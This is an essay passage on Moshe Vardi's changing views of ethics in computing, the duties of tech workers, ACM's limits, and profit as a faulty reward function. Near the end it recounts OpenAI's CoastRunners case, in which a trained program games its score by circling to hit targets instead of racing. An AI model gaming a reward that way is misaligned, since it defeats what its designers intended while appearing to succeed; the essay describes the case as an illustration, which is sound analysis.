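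In his 2019 column, Vardi called criticism of "unethical" business models misguided, but by March 2022 his view of surveillance capitalism had shifted. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* he wrote that it was perfectly legal but unethical, because it would be very hard to argue that it supports the public good, as ACM's code of ethics requires. He was also troubled by Google's treatment of its own critics. The company had parted acrimoniously with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google co-authors. It then fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. One ACM conference suspended Google's sponsorship, but Google still supported the million-dollar prize for the Turing Award, ACM's highest honor.

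The NYU Center for Responsible AI's *How to be an Ethical Computer Scientist* (2023) announced a February 2023 talk by Vardi on the premise that profits drive corporations and only people can be expected to act ethically. In 2019, his equally low expectations of corporations had led him to look to the law. Now he also looked to the people who work for them. A month later, he wrote about responsibility for AI in his *Communications of the ACM* column *Who Is Responsible Around Here?* (2023). The magazine's summary of the column urges people to stop talking about "Responsible AI" and computing professionals to accept responsibility themselves.

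In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, published in January 2025, Vardi stands by his call for regulation but now concedes that computing has an ethics crisis too. He asks whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech and answers, "It depends." He thinks most people would agree that working for Big Tobacco is unethical. His harder case is Uber under former chief executive Travis Kalanick, when the company skirted regulations and dismissed safety issues. Vardi accepts that many employees did not know this. Many others knew and stayed, and a whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 company files to the *Guardian* only in 2022.

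The Uber case is a firmer basis for blame than a prediction from 1950, because Uber's employees knew about particular misconduct at their own company while it was happening. Wiener was in a similar position in 1949, when he refused to advise a corporation on automatic control.

### How much can one worker do?

Anonymous commenters on Slashdot's *Is It Ethical To Work For Big Tech?* raised serious practical objections to the 2025 column. One argued that a single employee or a small group will not sway a large company, while a union able to strike might. Another wrote that people work where they can because they have to pay for food and housing. A third pointed out that engineers in other fields often have formal authority to stop a dangerous project, and that software engineers do not.

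The objection about earning a living is weaker for the people Vardi has in mind. He says his undergraduates can probably earn more in their first Silicon Valley jobs than an assistant professor does, and people with such offers usually have other choices.

Vardi largely accepts the point about power and answers that technologists should act together. In *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, a 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM*, he argues that researchers acting individually cannot resolve the worries about AI, just as individual actions cannot deal with climate change. He wants a professional society to take up the work of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which formed in the early 1980s and dissolved in 2013. The group was founded to oppose a planned US missile-defense system, arguing that nobody could write software reliable enough for it. Vardi has long wanted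 ACM to lead such an effort. In March 2020, according to *Communications of the ACM*, he proposed adding the words "for the public good" to its statement of purpose.

ACM probably cannot do this. In the July 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, editor-in-chief James Larus argues that ACM has become a publisher. Memberships brought in $1.4 million of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, and its digital library brought in $19.3 million. Larus writes that he has not seen ACM's name in the recent debates about the future of AI. The task is also much harder than it was for the 140 people at Asilomar, because AI researchers are spread over several societies and more than 13,000 people attended a single machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, in 2023.

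In his column in the same issue, Vardi calls on ACM to hold a deep conversation about the future of the profession. Coding agents now threaten the entry-level jobs his students hoped for, and he writes that a field accustomed to disrupting others has disrupted itself. That threat gives technologists a selfish reason to organize, which they lacked when the losses fell on factory workers.

Wiener's conduct supports both sides of this dispute. His refusals and his offer to the auto workers' union suggest that people with little power can still look for allies and decide what they will contribute to. But his actions did not stop the automatic factory, and it would be unfair to blame him for that.

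Responsibility is also hard to assign to any one person when many people influence a system. Porter, Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands" in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2023). Vardi admits that not everyone in computing decides which products to release, but he argues that every computing professional is part of the industry because companies build on academic research and hire people whom universities trained.

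That makes a very large group of people responsible. One Slashdot commenter wrote a driver for a Wi-Fi chip and says people have used it both to kill and to save lives, though mostly to read email and watch cat videos. If he is as responsible as the head of a social media company, calling someone responsible gives little guidance. It is more reasonable to hold people responsible in proportion to what they knew and what they could have changed. Vardi comes closer to this view when he asks how ACM should hold company officers and technical leaders to account.

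Governments and the public also share responsibility. Vardi says that people can blame Big Tech for the harm to children, but that society ultimately allowed it. He also warns that industries present systemic problems as matters of personal choice to avoid regulation, and gives plastic recycling as an example. His own appeal to workers carries a similar risk, because a company may prefer a staff ethics course to a new law. He therefore has good reason to keep calling for regulation as well as appealing to workers.

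### Profit as a reward function

Vardi calls himself a realist about technology, and he titled his January 2026 column in *Communications of the ACM* *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism*. He told Steffen that technology can do amazing things, but that a society driven by capitalism pursues profit recklessly and discovers the damage later. One way to explain this is with an idea from AI research, the faulty reward function. A reward function is the measure that engineers train a machine to maximize, and it is faulty when the machine can score high without doing what people wanted.

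OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known example. OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

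Wiener's learning machine, which wins a war game on points but sacrifices the country, has the same fault as the CoastRunners program. Both work properly, but their scores are poor measures of the goal. Wiener warned of this fault more than fifty years before the CoastRunners program showed it in a harmless setting.

Vardi's complaint about the pursuit of profit fits the same description, with a company in place of the program. Profit is the score, and the public good is what society hoped to get from the competition. Adam Smith argued that merchants who pursue their own gain also advance the interest of society, which would make profit a good score. Vardi replied in 2025 that nothing in theory guarantees this for every market, and he cited climate change as a failure. Wiener had also objected to profit as a measure, in the passage on buying and selling from *Cybernetics* that opens Adamson's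 *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* urges AI practitioners to work consciously for the common good, but grants that commercial interest tends to guide widely used technologies. If profit is a faulty reward function, practitioners' good intentions won't fix it, because companies will still reward whatever raises profit. OpenAI's researchers could change how their boat-steering program was scored, but no engineer can change what investors reward. Legislators can make harmful conduct less profitable through fines, taxes and bans, so the comparison supports the regulation Vardi has wanted since 2019. It does not excuse the employees, because they, unlike the program, can understand what profit fails to measure.
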